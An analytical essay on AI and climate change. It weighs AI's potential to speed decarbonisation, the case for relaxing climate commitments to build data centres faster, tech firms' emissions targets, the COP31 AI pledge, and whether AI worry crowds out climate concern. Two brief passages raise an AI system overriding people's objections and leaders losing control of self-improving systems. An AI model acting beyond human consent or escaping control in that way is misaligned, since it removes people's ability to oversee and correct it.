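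New energy technologies often take decades to get from the laboratory to the market, according to the IEA, and faster research could shorten that. In its 2023 plan for reaching net zero by 2050, the agency expected about 35% of the emissions cuts in 2050 to come from technologies not yet on the market. AI could speed up research on steel, cement and aviation, and on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Today's carbon removal machines need roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne, so removing the world's annual emissions would take more than twice its current electricity supply. The laws of physics set a minimum of about 130 kilowatt-hours per tonne. No real machine could reach that minimum, but there is a lot of room for improvement.

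However, about 65% of the cuts in the IEA's plan would come from technologies that people can already buy. These technologies spread slowly mainly because owners keep old equipment, projects wait for permits and connections, and governments lack support for change. DeepMind's materials tool, for example, has predicted more than 2 million crystal structures, which according to Stern and colleagues is over 45 times as many as scientists had previously identified, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

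Old equipment would delay the benefits of even a perfect invention. Suppose that from tomorrow every new power plant, car, boiler and furnace were completely clean. If existing equipment lasts 25 years and its ages are evenly spread, emissions fall in a straight line to zero, and

remaining emissions = annual emissions × lifetime ÷ 2 = 35 × 25 ÷ 2 ≈ 440 billion tonnes

That would add about 0.2 °C of warming. Because owners have already paid for their existing plants, they would scrap them sooner only if building and running a new plant cost less than just running the old one. Very advanced AI might make clean energy that cheap, particularly if it could also run the factories and build the plants. This is the most plausible way for AI to speed up the transition dramatically.

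Permits and grid connections would then become the main constraint. AI companies already face this constraint with their own data centres, despite having some of the largest investment budgets in the world. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* contrasts the speed of AI with that of the physical, social and economic systems it depends on. Software can avoid some of these obstacles. The IEA estimates that AI tools already available could free up 175 GW of capacity on existing transmission lines. But a new line still has to cross someone's land, and a community may refuse it however good its design.

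Political consent is harder still to win. Coal miners, cattle farmers and oil-exporting states would lose from a rapid transition even if the world gained overall. Cheap solar power has not stopped the Trump administration from protecting coal plants, and another cheap alternative might not either. AI could suggest fairer ways to compensate the losers, and very cheap clean energy would leave more money to pay them, but AI could not consent on their behalf. A system powerful enough to impose the transition over their objections would be an example of the loss of control that people worried about AI want to prevent.

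Hopes that AI will solve climate change and fears that it will cause a catastrophe often rest on the same forecast of rapid progress in AI. An AI system that could redesign the world's energy supply within a decade would need abilities far beyond those of today's systems, and its developers would have to keep it under control while it used them. People who think such a system is likely soon therefore have more reason to fund AI safety, while anyone who doubts it has less reason to fear an AI catastrophe but also can't expect AI to solve climate change.

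## The argument for relaxing climate commitments to build AI faster

Some technology leaders hope AI will solve climate change, so they want companies and governments to build data centres as fast as possible and to accept the extra emissions if clean power can't keep up.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument on 1 October 2024 at an energy summit held by a think tank he funds. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, a hostile account, says the think tank exists to promote his goal of getting the US military to adopt AI aggressively. Schmidt expected high power bills to make companies use energy more efficiently, but said AI's "enormous needs" would outweigh those gains, according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*. When an interviewer asked whether the world could meet those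 needs and its climate goals too, he replied that it would not meet the goals because "we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

Filled out with the national-security case that others make, the argument is roughly this:

1. The world will miss its climate targets whatever AI companies do.
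2. More capable AI has a good chance of solving much of the climate problem.
3. Rival countries and companies will keep building, so anyone who holds back loses the lead.
4. Climate commitments slow down the building of AI.

Therefore governments and companies should relax those commitments and accept the emissions.

The claim about rivals is central to American policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that US power capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid, and that American dominance in AI depended on changing this. It also promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma". The argument also depends on the claim that climate commitments slow AI down, which its proponents seldom state.

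### Targets the world will miss anyway

Schmidt was probably right that the world will miss its most ambitious climate goal, since the UN now expects warming to pass 1.5 °C. But how far warming goes beyond that still matters. UNEP's figures suggest that if governments kept all their promises, they would prevent about 0.7 °C of warming compared with current policies. Using the forecast to justify relaxing commitments also makes it more likely to come true, because every emitter could drop its promise on the grounds that others will break theirs.

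Schmidt's defenders could make a better argument, that slowing down data centres would do almost nothing to limit warming because they add only about a thousandth of a degree per decade at the rates the IEA expects. This would hold even if the world were on course to meet its climate targets. But it supports exempting data centres only while their emissions stay small, and Schmidt was predicting that their energy needs would be enormous.

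Exempting the richest companies may also weaken other companies' climate commitments. Meta wants at least two-thirds of its suppliers to set science-aligned emissions targets by the end of 2026. A supplier in Taiwan or Vietnam with much thinner profits will find it easier to refuse if Meta relaxes its own targets. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be slight.

### What the bet has to pay

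Whether AI can deliver large cuts is very uncertain, and many of the likeliest ones come from specialised models that need little power. But suppose general-purpose AI does eventually cut emissions, and that relaxing commitments brings those cuts forward. The bet pays off for the climate if

cuts per year × years gained > plant emissions per year × years the plants run

Gas plants supplying 20 gigawatts of data-centre demand would emit about 60 million tonnes a year, or 1.8 billion tonnes over 30 years. If they brought the benefits of AI forward by one year, AI would have to cut emissions by more than 1.8 billion tonnes a year to offset the plants' emissions. That exceeds the 1.4 billion tonnes the IEA expects from wide adoption of today's tools. If the plants closed after ten years, a cut of 0.6 billion tonnes a year would be enough.

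The bet can therefore be reasonable, but only for someone confident about both the emissions cuts and the time gained. She should also multiply the left side by her probability that AI lowers emissions at all. If faster economic growth and cheaper oil outweigh the savings, as they do in the middle case for 2035, building AI faster makes emissions rise sooner.

Schmidt might answer that AI capable of curing diseases is worth some carbon emissions. That is a good reason to build AI, but it is a different argument, and people in hot, poor countries would bear the harm while the benefits may go mostly to others. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, made this objection in November 2026, when he said that companies cannot ask people to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality today "in exchange for promises of a better tomorrow" (The Straits Times, *AI boom could increase reliance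 on fossil fuels, strain grids*).

### Rivals who will not wait

The claim that rivals will keep building is the most plausible of the four. A company that paused alone would probably lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the United States can't make China pause.

However, every competitor can make the same argument. If Washington relaxes its climate rules because Beijing might, and Beijing relaxes its own in response, both emit more and neither gains an advantage. Climate policy has had this problem for decades, because each country bears the cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. The usual remedy is an agreement that binds all sides. People who use the AI race to justify extra emissions therefore have a reason to seek such an agreement, but the United States has stayed away from the UN climate talks for two years in a row.

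Competing with China also doesn't require dropping climate goals. China expanded its grid partly by adding more than 350 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024, though it still burns a lot of coal. An American government that only wanted as much power as possible, as soon as possible, would welcome solar farms and batteries along with gas. The Trump administration's July 2025 order to speed up permits for data centres covers gas turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, and other power sources that can run on demand, but not wind or solar on their own. National security may be a reason to speed up permits, but it doesn't explain that exclusion.

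### Whether climate commitments slow AI down

Relaxing climate commitments would do little to remove most of the known obstacles to building data centres, such as the waits for grid connections and turbines. The IEA's figures on hourly matching also suggest that clean power is affordable for most hours of the year.

An opinion piece for Common Dreams takes the opposite side from Schmidt but shares his assumption that rapid AI development conflicts with a stable climate, and argues that it is becoming clear people cannot have both. If clean power could meet most of AI's electricity demand at a similar price, Schmidt and the piece both exaggerate the conflict.

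Climate commitments do conflict with building AI quickly when a company wants a very large amount of power in one place within two or three years. Meta's Hyperion development in rural Louisiana may eventually need 5 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reported in March that three gas plants would supply a large Meta data centre there while the company invested in solar elsewhere. By November the plan for Hyperion included ten gas plants, according to TechRadar's *Meta admits its 2030 net-zero target may not survive the AI boom*. In July Meta left RE100, a group of companies committed to renewable electricity, because its investments in gas conflicted with the membership rules. If efficient gas plants supplied all 5 gigawatts and the site ran at 70% of capacity, they would emit about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as Meta's reported footprint for 2025.

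### What the four largest builders have changed

Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026) compares the four companies' newest sustainability reports, which cover 2025 or, for Microsoft, its 2025 financial year.

| Company | Main target | Emissions (million tonnes) | Change in a year | The target in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 80.9 | +16% | Kept |
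| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 20.3 | +25% | Kept |
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | 14.5 or 18.8 | +18% | Kept, without interim steps |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | 11.9 | +45% | Under review |

News outlets give two totals for Google, probably because they count its suppliers' emissions differently.

No company in the table has formally moved its deadline, and none of the deadlines has passed. Meta has come closest to doing so. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that Meta's executives wrote that they were "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date. They blamed AI's unexpected growth, long queues to connect clean power and slow supply chains for low-carbon building materials. Meta also has a supporting target to keep emissions from its suppliers and other indirect sources no higher than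 in 2021. Clancy reports that these emissions are more than double that level, so Meta will almost certainly miss this target unless it changes it.

Google has loosened its goals less openly. The Québec newspaper Le Devoir noticed that Google's 2026 report no longer contains the roadmap of interim steps to 2030, according to ChannelNews' *Objectifs climatiques : que sont devenues les belles promesses d'Amazon et de Google ?* (2026). *구글 온실가스 배출량 역대 최대폭 증가···AI 집중 영향* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes a shift from cutting total emissions to keeping them from growing faster than the business. ChannelNews reports that Google's emissions grew faster than its sales in 2025, so Google missed even that goal if sales are the measure.

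Google's clean power purchases have had some effect, at least on its reported emissions. Its electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, but emissions from its own operations fell by 2%, according to Bug's *Google u eri umjetne inteligencije ima skok potražnje za strujom*, a Croatian report. Its supply chain emissions rose by 25%, partly because many of the factories that make its hardware run on Asian grids that rely heavily on fossil fuels.

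Amazon has added a goal of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from the 2019 level by 2030. With that cut, its emissions from electricity would still rise above the 2019 level if its power use grew more than 2.9-fold. Google's electricity use grew 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2025. If Amazon's grew as much between 2019 and 2030, it could meet the goal and still emit about 22% more from electricity than in 2019.

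Much of the recent rise in Microsoft's reported emissions came from a change in accounting. The company stopped using certificates from existing wind and solar farms to lower its reported emissions. Its emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% while its electricity use rose by 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Purchased electricity went from 2% of its footprint to 13%, according to Facilities Dive (2026). Had those emissions grown only as fast as electricity use, Microsoft's total would have risen by about 11% instead of 25%. The new figure is closer to what the power plants emitted, so part of the reported increase reflects more accurate accounting. Even an 11% rise moves Microsoft further from its promise to be carbon negative within five years.

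None of the four has used Schmidt's argument to justify these changes. Microsoft wrote that it did not see the growth of AI "as a reason to step back" and was not lowering its ambition, though its sustainability chief declined to tell Axios directly that it was on track for 2030. The companies point to their very large clean energy contracts. But only about 12 of the more than 30 gigawatts Meta has contracted are operating, and about half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity is still at the planning stage, according to S&P Global (2026). The companies are doing much of what Schmidt recommended while rejecting his conclusion, and keeping their promises depends on the delayed projects being completed.

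Verma and Covatariu (2026), in *Net zero planning needs an AI update*, note that the people who designed net-zero targets did not plan for AI's electricity demand. They want governments to keep the targets and add this demand to their plans. That seems better than dropping the targets or keeping the old plans, because a government that expects more demand can build more clean power and grid lines.

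### Coal closures, gas permits and American policy

Governments and utilities have relaxed their climate commitments more than the companies have. In Nebraska, Meta's growing demand for electricity delayed the closure of a coal plant, according to *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta*, a shareholder resolution published by the investor network PRI. The Trump administration's orders to keep coal plants open go further. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies start building the parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before they have an air permit, which makes the permit harder to refuse because construction is already under way.

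Some of these changes do more harm than others. Faster permitting can also help clean projects, and Meta's executives blame slow permitting for some of their delays with clean power. Keeping an old coal plant open does much more damage per unit of electricity than building a modern gas plant. Keeping a coal plant open for two more years while a grid line is built does far less damage than keeping it open for twenty.

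Some politicians have asked companies to defend this trade-off. In a letter to Meta, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee asked how the company's gas-powered projects were consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C and, if they were not, "why you don't think that matters". Schmidt's remarks are one possible answer. Meta's published answer is that it still intends to reach net zero but is reconsidering the date.

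### Data centres at the COP31 summit

Data centres were discussed at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but only outside the formal negotiations. In June, Guterres had called on AI companies to disclose their data centres' environmental impact and to power them with renewables by 2030 (The National, *UN chief launches AI green charter to curb data centres*, 2026). In September, the Turkish hosts told reporters that AI's climate footprint would be a priority at the summit (CNA, *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority*, 2026).

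The main result was COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which Turkey and the UN's digital agency launched on 16 November. Signatories promise to power AI infrastructure more cleanly, report its environmental impact and support the use of AI for the climate. Its text describes these aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations. Governments can also tick a box to "progressively require" low-emission power for AI. Signatories are to review their progress at each summit until 2030.

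Eleven governments had signed the pledge soon after the summit, including Germany, Brazil and South Korea, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). The United States and China had not. China's Alibaba was the only very large technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own targets, and Meta, Microsoft and Google did not reply to questions, according to Asianet Newsable's *World's Biggest Tech Firms Snub AI Climate Pledge At COP31*. The pledge stays open for signature until the next summit.

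Campaigners wanted much more, and Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many European countries to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres. A member of the group warned that the pledge could become a green label for the status quo, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026).

The negotiators failed to agree on a final political text. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's account of the summit covered more than a dozen strands of the negotiations, none of them about AI or data centres. Governments that could not agree on fossil fuels were never likely to agree on a binding rule for data centres, which use a small share of them.

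Around 80 countries also backed a voluntary target to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35% by 2035. Data centres could make this target harder to reach. Bruce Douglas, who heads the Global Renewables Alliance, said that they are outbidding other customers for power, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Solar power used by a data centre cannot also run heat pumps and electric buses. If clean power is scarce, AI can therefore slow the replacement of oil and gas even when it runs entirely on renewable energy.

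### Why people who fear AI mostly want the opposite

People who rank AI risk first and people who want to relax climate commitments both say that AI matters more than climate change, but most of those who rank AI risk first want companies to build AI more slowly. Relaxing climate rules for data centres does nothing for AI safety and probably gives researchers less time to work on it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the most prominent recent example of the first group. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on how fast AI advances. The Straits Times reported that climate campaigners at COP31 echoed the call for a slowdown, for a different reason. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam who studies the environmental effects of computing, told the newspaper that AI should slow down if it can't grow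 without using more fossil fuel or putting more pressure on electricity grids.

Clean power would remove much of de Vries-Gao's objection, but it would not make a dangerous AI system any safer. A discovery that let companies train powerful models with a tenth of the electricity would please climate campaigners but might alarm Amodei, because many more people could then build such models.

Slowing AI would help the climate only a little. Under the IEA's forecast for AI-focused data centers, delaying their growth by a year would reduce electricity use in 2030 by about 90 TWh and emissions by about 30 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the world's total. The benefit might be even smaller if companies trained new models more slowly but kept selling more of the existing ones.

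A few people both fear AI and want to build it quickly. Schmidt told a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk", meaning it could harm or kill a great many people. In the 2024 remarks he called AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence" and acknowledged that people may make mistakes with it. His fear is consistent with his wish for speed if he thinks the greatest danger is that a hostile country builds the technology first. Someone more worried about losing control of AI should want more time, whoever is ahead.

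Ord accepts the risk ranking but not the case for relaxing climate commitments, since he also supports strong action on emissions. Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the ranking and the case for relaxing commitments. Guterres ranks neither problem first and wants governments to control both.

In September 2026, President Trump called concerns about global warming and about AI a "hoax", as Gearino (2026) reported in *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*. His policies on power plants resemble those Schmidt's argument would support, but his position doesn't depend on that argument. Schmidt accepted that emissions are a problem and claimed that AI was worth it, whereas someone who thinks warming is a hoax sees no harm to weigh. Evidence that AI will not cut emissions would therefore weaken Schmidt's case but not Trump's.

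### Gas plants and lost leads

Whether the extra emissions are worth accepting depends partly on which mistake would be easier to undo. A gas plant runs for decades unless a government pays its owner to close it early, and its past emissions are hard to remove from the atmosphere.

Some supporters of speed reply that a lost lead in AI would last just as long. If AI systems can improve themselves, they argue, a country that is six months ahead might soon be years ahead, with military and economic advantages that nobody else could reverse. A few million tonnes of carbon dioxide would matter little by comparison. But this argument depends on an intelligence explosion, and the evidence on whether one is possible is inconclusive. Without one, a country that falls behind can catch up by copying its rivals and buying better chips. An intelligence explosion would also put the leader in the greatest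 danger of losing control of its own systems, so the prospect of one is the best reason not to rush.

The case for speed supports temporary gas plants better than permanent ones. If the next few years are decisive, a government could issue permits that expire after five years unless the owner captures the carbon. The 20 gigawatts of demand would then cause about 0.3 billion tonnes of emissions instead of 1.8 billion. Developers would pay more per unit of power because they would have less time to recover the plant's cost, but a gas plant costs a small fraction of what the data centre and its chips do. A company that refused such a permit would want cheap gas for decades, which the race with China does not justify.

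## Whether worry about AI crowds out worry about climate change

Alarm about AI could set back climate action even if nobody built another data centre. Stokes and the activists in Harlan's article fear that AI is taking attention away from warming. If they are right, people who put AI risk first are doing some harm, which they should subtract from any good they do.

*Crowding out* is a loss of concern, money or political time for one problem that results from a gain for another:

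crowding out = attention to climate without the AI alarm − attention to climate with it

A drop in climate coverage after September 2026 would not show that AI caused it, because nobody can observe how much coverage there would have been without AI. Concern about AI could also crowd out climate change in four ways: people may worry less about warming, editors may publish fewer stories about it, political leaders may stop raising it, and donors or skilled workers may leave for AI. These can happen separately. For example, a newspaper can stop writing about heatwaves while its readers fear them as much as before, and a climate charity can lose its biggest donor without any voters changing their minds.

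### The finite pool of worry

According to what psychologists call the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so when one danger alarms them more, others should alarm them less. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces the hypothesis to a 1997 chapter by the psychologist Elke Weber, who wanted to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls. According to *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*, she coined the phrase in 2006.

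Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that worry drives people's decisions about danger, so people who are not alarmed do not take precautions. She also advised campaigners to be careful when raising concern about warming, because doing so might lower concern about other risks. Today the fear is that worry about AI will lower concern about climate change.

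The idea that one worry can crowd out another drew more notice after the 2008 financial crisis. Studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh concluded that the recession had displaced concern about the climate, and that people expressed this partly as doubt that warming was real or serious. But those years also included the failed Copenhagen climate summit and a controversy over emails stolen from climate scientists, so the recession may not have been the only cause.

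### Climate worry during the pandemic

No published study seems to have tested whether worry about AI lowers worry about climate change. The closest large test is the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave almost everyone a new and frightening problem at once.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Surveying the same people twice avoids the chance differences that can arise between separate samples. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving down a point. People also agreed slightly more in 2020 that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Climate change was the bigger threat to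 the future of the world for 55% of respondents, and COVID was for 33%. They split almost evenly on which was the bigger threat to the UK.

One weakness is that other events over those 14 months, such as the youth climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and Britain's adoption of a net-zero law, might have raised climate concern and hidden a loss. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about several such events and found no significant link between having heard about them and changes in people's views. This makes a hidden loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

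Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell during the pandemic. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of the tweets that Evensen and colleagues could locate in the UK contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the share was 0.064%, a fall of 56%. "Covid" appeared in 1.5% of tweets over those six months. If pandemic tweets had displaced every other subject equally, climate's share would have shrunk by only about 1.5%, or 15% if people tweeted about the pandemic ten times as often as they used the word "covid". Climate may have lost more than that because the pandemic competed with it for the same kind of serious public conversation. Lockdowns also stopped the marches that people had been tweeting about, and a fall in tweets for that reason is not crowding out of attention in the psychological sense.

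In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. An earlier poster by the same team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes the data: about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about COVID increased tended to worry more about climate change as well. As news coverage of COVID rose, coverage of climate and terrorism fell, while coverage of the economy and unemployment rose. This suggests that a new danger draws attention away from subjects that seem unrelated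 to it and toward those that seem connected.

Some research suggests that worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID cases and deaths, and interpreted this as support for Weber's original hypothesis, although the number of tweets measures attention better than worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it examined what the tweets said. In nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022, people used fewer words expressing fear and anxiety when COVID surged, even after controlling for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But the words in a tweet are a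 rough guide to what its author feels, and people who tweet about climate change are not typical of the public, so surveys that ask people directly seem to be better evidence.

COVID closed schools and killed people's relatives, and by 2026 AI had done nothing comparable to ordinary people. If COVID barely lowered worry about climate change, warnings about AI probably will not lower it much either. This inference is weaker because the acute phase of the pandemic passed within a few years, while alarm about AI could last for decades. Also, hardly anyone presented COVID as a replacement for climate change, whereas writers like Harlan ask directly whether AI has overtaken it. Telling people that one danger outranks another might reduce their concern about the lower-ranked one, even if frightening them about something else does not. No one has tested this, although an experiment would be cheap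 to run.

### AI headlines in three experiments

Critics of AI doom have made a similar complaint, that stories of extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

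As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by an amount too small to distinguish from chance in the third. One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, and the third experiment, the largest, showed no such fall.

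In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "not automatically" is about right, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing months of front pages. The experiment also cannot detect crowding out in newsrooms, because the researchers chose what everyone read.

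The result applies only partly to climate change. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may well become more suspicious of AI in general and so take its present harms more seriously. That suspicion would not make them more concerned about climate change unless they connected the two issues. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important people considered other societal issues, but their article does not report the results. Their data are public, so if climate change was one of those issues, other researchers could check whether concern about it changed.

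### Polls that asked about both problems

GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* offers the clearest comparison, because it asked people to rate both problems on the same scale. The survey covered 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories in July and August 2023. Of these, 64% rated climate change a "very serious" global challenge, and 26% said the same of AI. Interviews began about a month after leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So the first major wave of warnings had not brought public concern about AI close to concern about climate change. However, a single poll can't show a trend, and the figure for climate change might have been a few points higher without the warnings.

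Concern about extinction followed the same order in Britain. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. Many specialists would put AI far higher and climate change far lower. The question is a poor way to measure crowding out over time, because it allows only three answers. A person who starts to worry about AI may have to leave climate change off the list even if she fears it as much as before.

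No 2026 poll seems to have repeated GlobeScan's question about both problems. According to Shor, 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That figure isn't comparable to GlobeScan's 64% for climate change, because one question was about what is possible and the other about how serious a problem is, and the surveys covered different populations three years apart.

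Some people see AI risk and climate change as competing priorities. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. If that group was typical, about 9% of the public disagreed partly because they thought other priorities mattered more. Their concern about other problems, including climate change, seems to have displaced concern about AI, which is close to what Weber warned of in 2006.

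### News coverage and leaders' time

The pandemic research suggests that AI is more likely to draw attention away from climate change than to reduce worry about it, which is what the activists said they feared. Counting climate stories before and after the September 2026 warnings would be the obvious test, but nobody seems to have published such counts. They would also be hard to interpret, because climate coverage normally rises around the UN summit in November and Europe's deadly heatwaves had already raised it that summer.

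Wars, rising prices and a shift to the right in many countries have also made climate policy a lower priority for governments, and the protest movement that brought millions onto the streets in 2019 has lost much of its force. Newsrooms follow events, so they would have run fewer climate stories even without warnings about AI. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, reports that some studies found worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts, though the evidence that people have a finite pool of worry is mixed overall. Direct evidence about war is recent. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the first major war since the Cold War in a society with established climate awareness.

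A better test would compare countries. If AI is responsible, climate coverage should have dropped most where the AI warnings got the most space, such as the United States, and much less where editors largely ignored them. If prices and wars are responsible, the drop should have started well before September 2026 and tracked them rather than the AI warnings.

Leaders' time is scarcer than newspaper space, because heads of government can raise only a few subjects when they meet. Harlan expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI safety but probably not climate change. That fits the activists' fear, but given Trump's view of global warming, AI is unlikely to be the reason for leaving climate change out. Barack Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in 2014, and the main change after that was in who was American president. Without AI, the leaders would presumably have spent longer on trade.

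Guterres is a more plausible case of crowding out. He cares enough about the climate that he would probably have used some of the few minutes he spent on AI at his 16 September press conference to talk about climate change instead.

### Donors and careers

No large climate funder appears to have announced that it was moving climate grants to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the source of most AI safety donations in 2025, was never a major funder of emissions cuts. Gates, a climate funder who now also warns about AI, is the closest example, but in his 2025 climate essay he argued for giving more weight to health and farming in poor countries, not to AI safety.

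The amount of money involved also limits how large the effect could be. Donations to AI safety probably grew by between $0.65 billion and $1.25 billion in 2026. Donations for cutting emissions were $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024, so they would have fallen by 4 to 11% if all of that growth had come out of them, enough to hurt many charities. But climate giving seems to have held up in 2025, and it is very unlikely that all the new money came from a single other cause.

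AI fortunes could even add to climate funding. If planned share listings lead to $37 billion of giving a year, as one estimate suggests they might, a twentieth of that would raise donations for cutting emissions by 10 to 16%. A private investor who leaves a battery start-up for an AI company is seeking profit, so any climate funding lost that way results from the AI boom rather than from worry about AI.

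The clearest documented shift from climate change to AI is in careers. 80,000 Hours has moved climate change down its ranking and now concentrates on AI, which has probably led some of its readers to choose AI over climate. The AI safety field may have grown by only about 440 full-time workers in 2026, while clean energy employs tens of millions of people. Losing 440 workers might affect the climate if they drafted climate laws or ran campaigns, but not if they were engineers. Nobody has recorded what new AI safety workers did before.

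### Data centres as a shared cause

The two concerns can also reinforce each other. *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. Nearly twice as many said AI would do more to hurt the environment as said it would do more to help. If people see AI and the climate as connected, news about one may bring attention to the other, as pandemic coverage did for unemployment.

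Some critics argue that alarm about AI does distract from environmental harm. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption asks people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. But Marx's essay was paired with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the danger of extinction is real, so the alarm over extinction gave at least one critic a prominent place to write about AI's environmental damage. Two essays are weak evidence, but they suggest that alarm about AI can also draw attention to objections like these.

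Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centres, which both climate campaigners and people who fear advanced AI can support. The proposal came up in *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, an interview in which Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, spoke to David Sirota, a former speechwriter for Sanders. Sirota co-wrote the story of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film about scientists who cannot get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. Its makers intended it as an allegory of climate change. Shapira told Sirota that he felt like one of those scientists. Sirota, who evidently worries about both climate change and AI, said that the AI danger should be "front of mind right now", though he does not consider himself a doomer.

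The alliance may not last. Schliesser notes that many environmentalists treat data centres as one more contributor to global warming, and people with that view could accept a data centre that ran on clean power, while someone afraid of losing control of AI could not. It is also unclear how much opposition to data centres makes people care about the climate in general, since residents often object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A 2025 US experiment that the economist Brodeur helped to run tested messages about AI's environmental impact and looked at energy conservation, which is a separate question from whether fear of AI changes concern about warming.

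Linking climate change to worry about AI could also distort climate priorities. The Americans in AP-NORC's survey were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat production or air travel. Livestock produce roughly 6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and aviation emits close to a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 0.2 billion for all the world's data centres. Fast growth and local effects justify more worry about data centres than their share of emissions suggests, but not by the factor of thirty that separates them from livestock. A climate campaign built on dislike of AI could win new supporters but direct their effort at one of the smaller sources of emissions.
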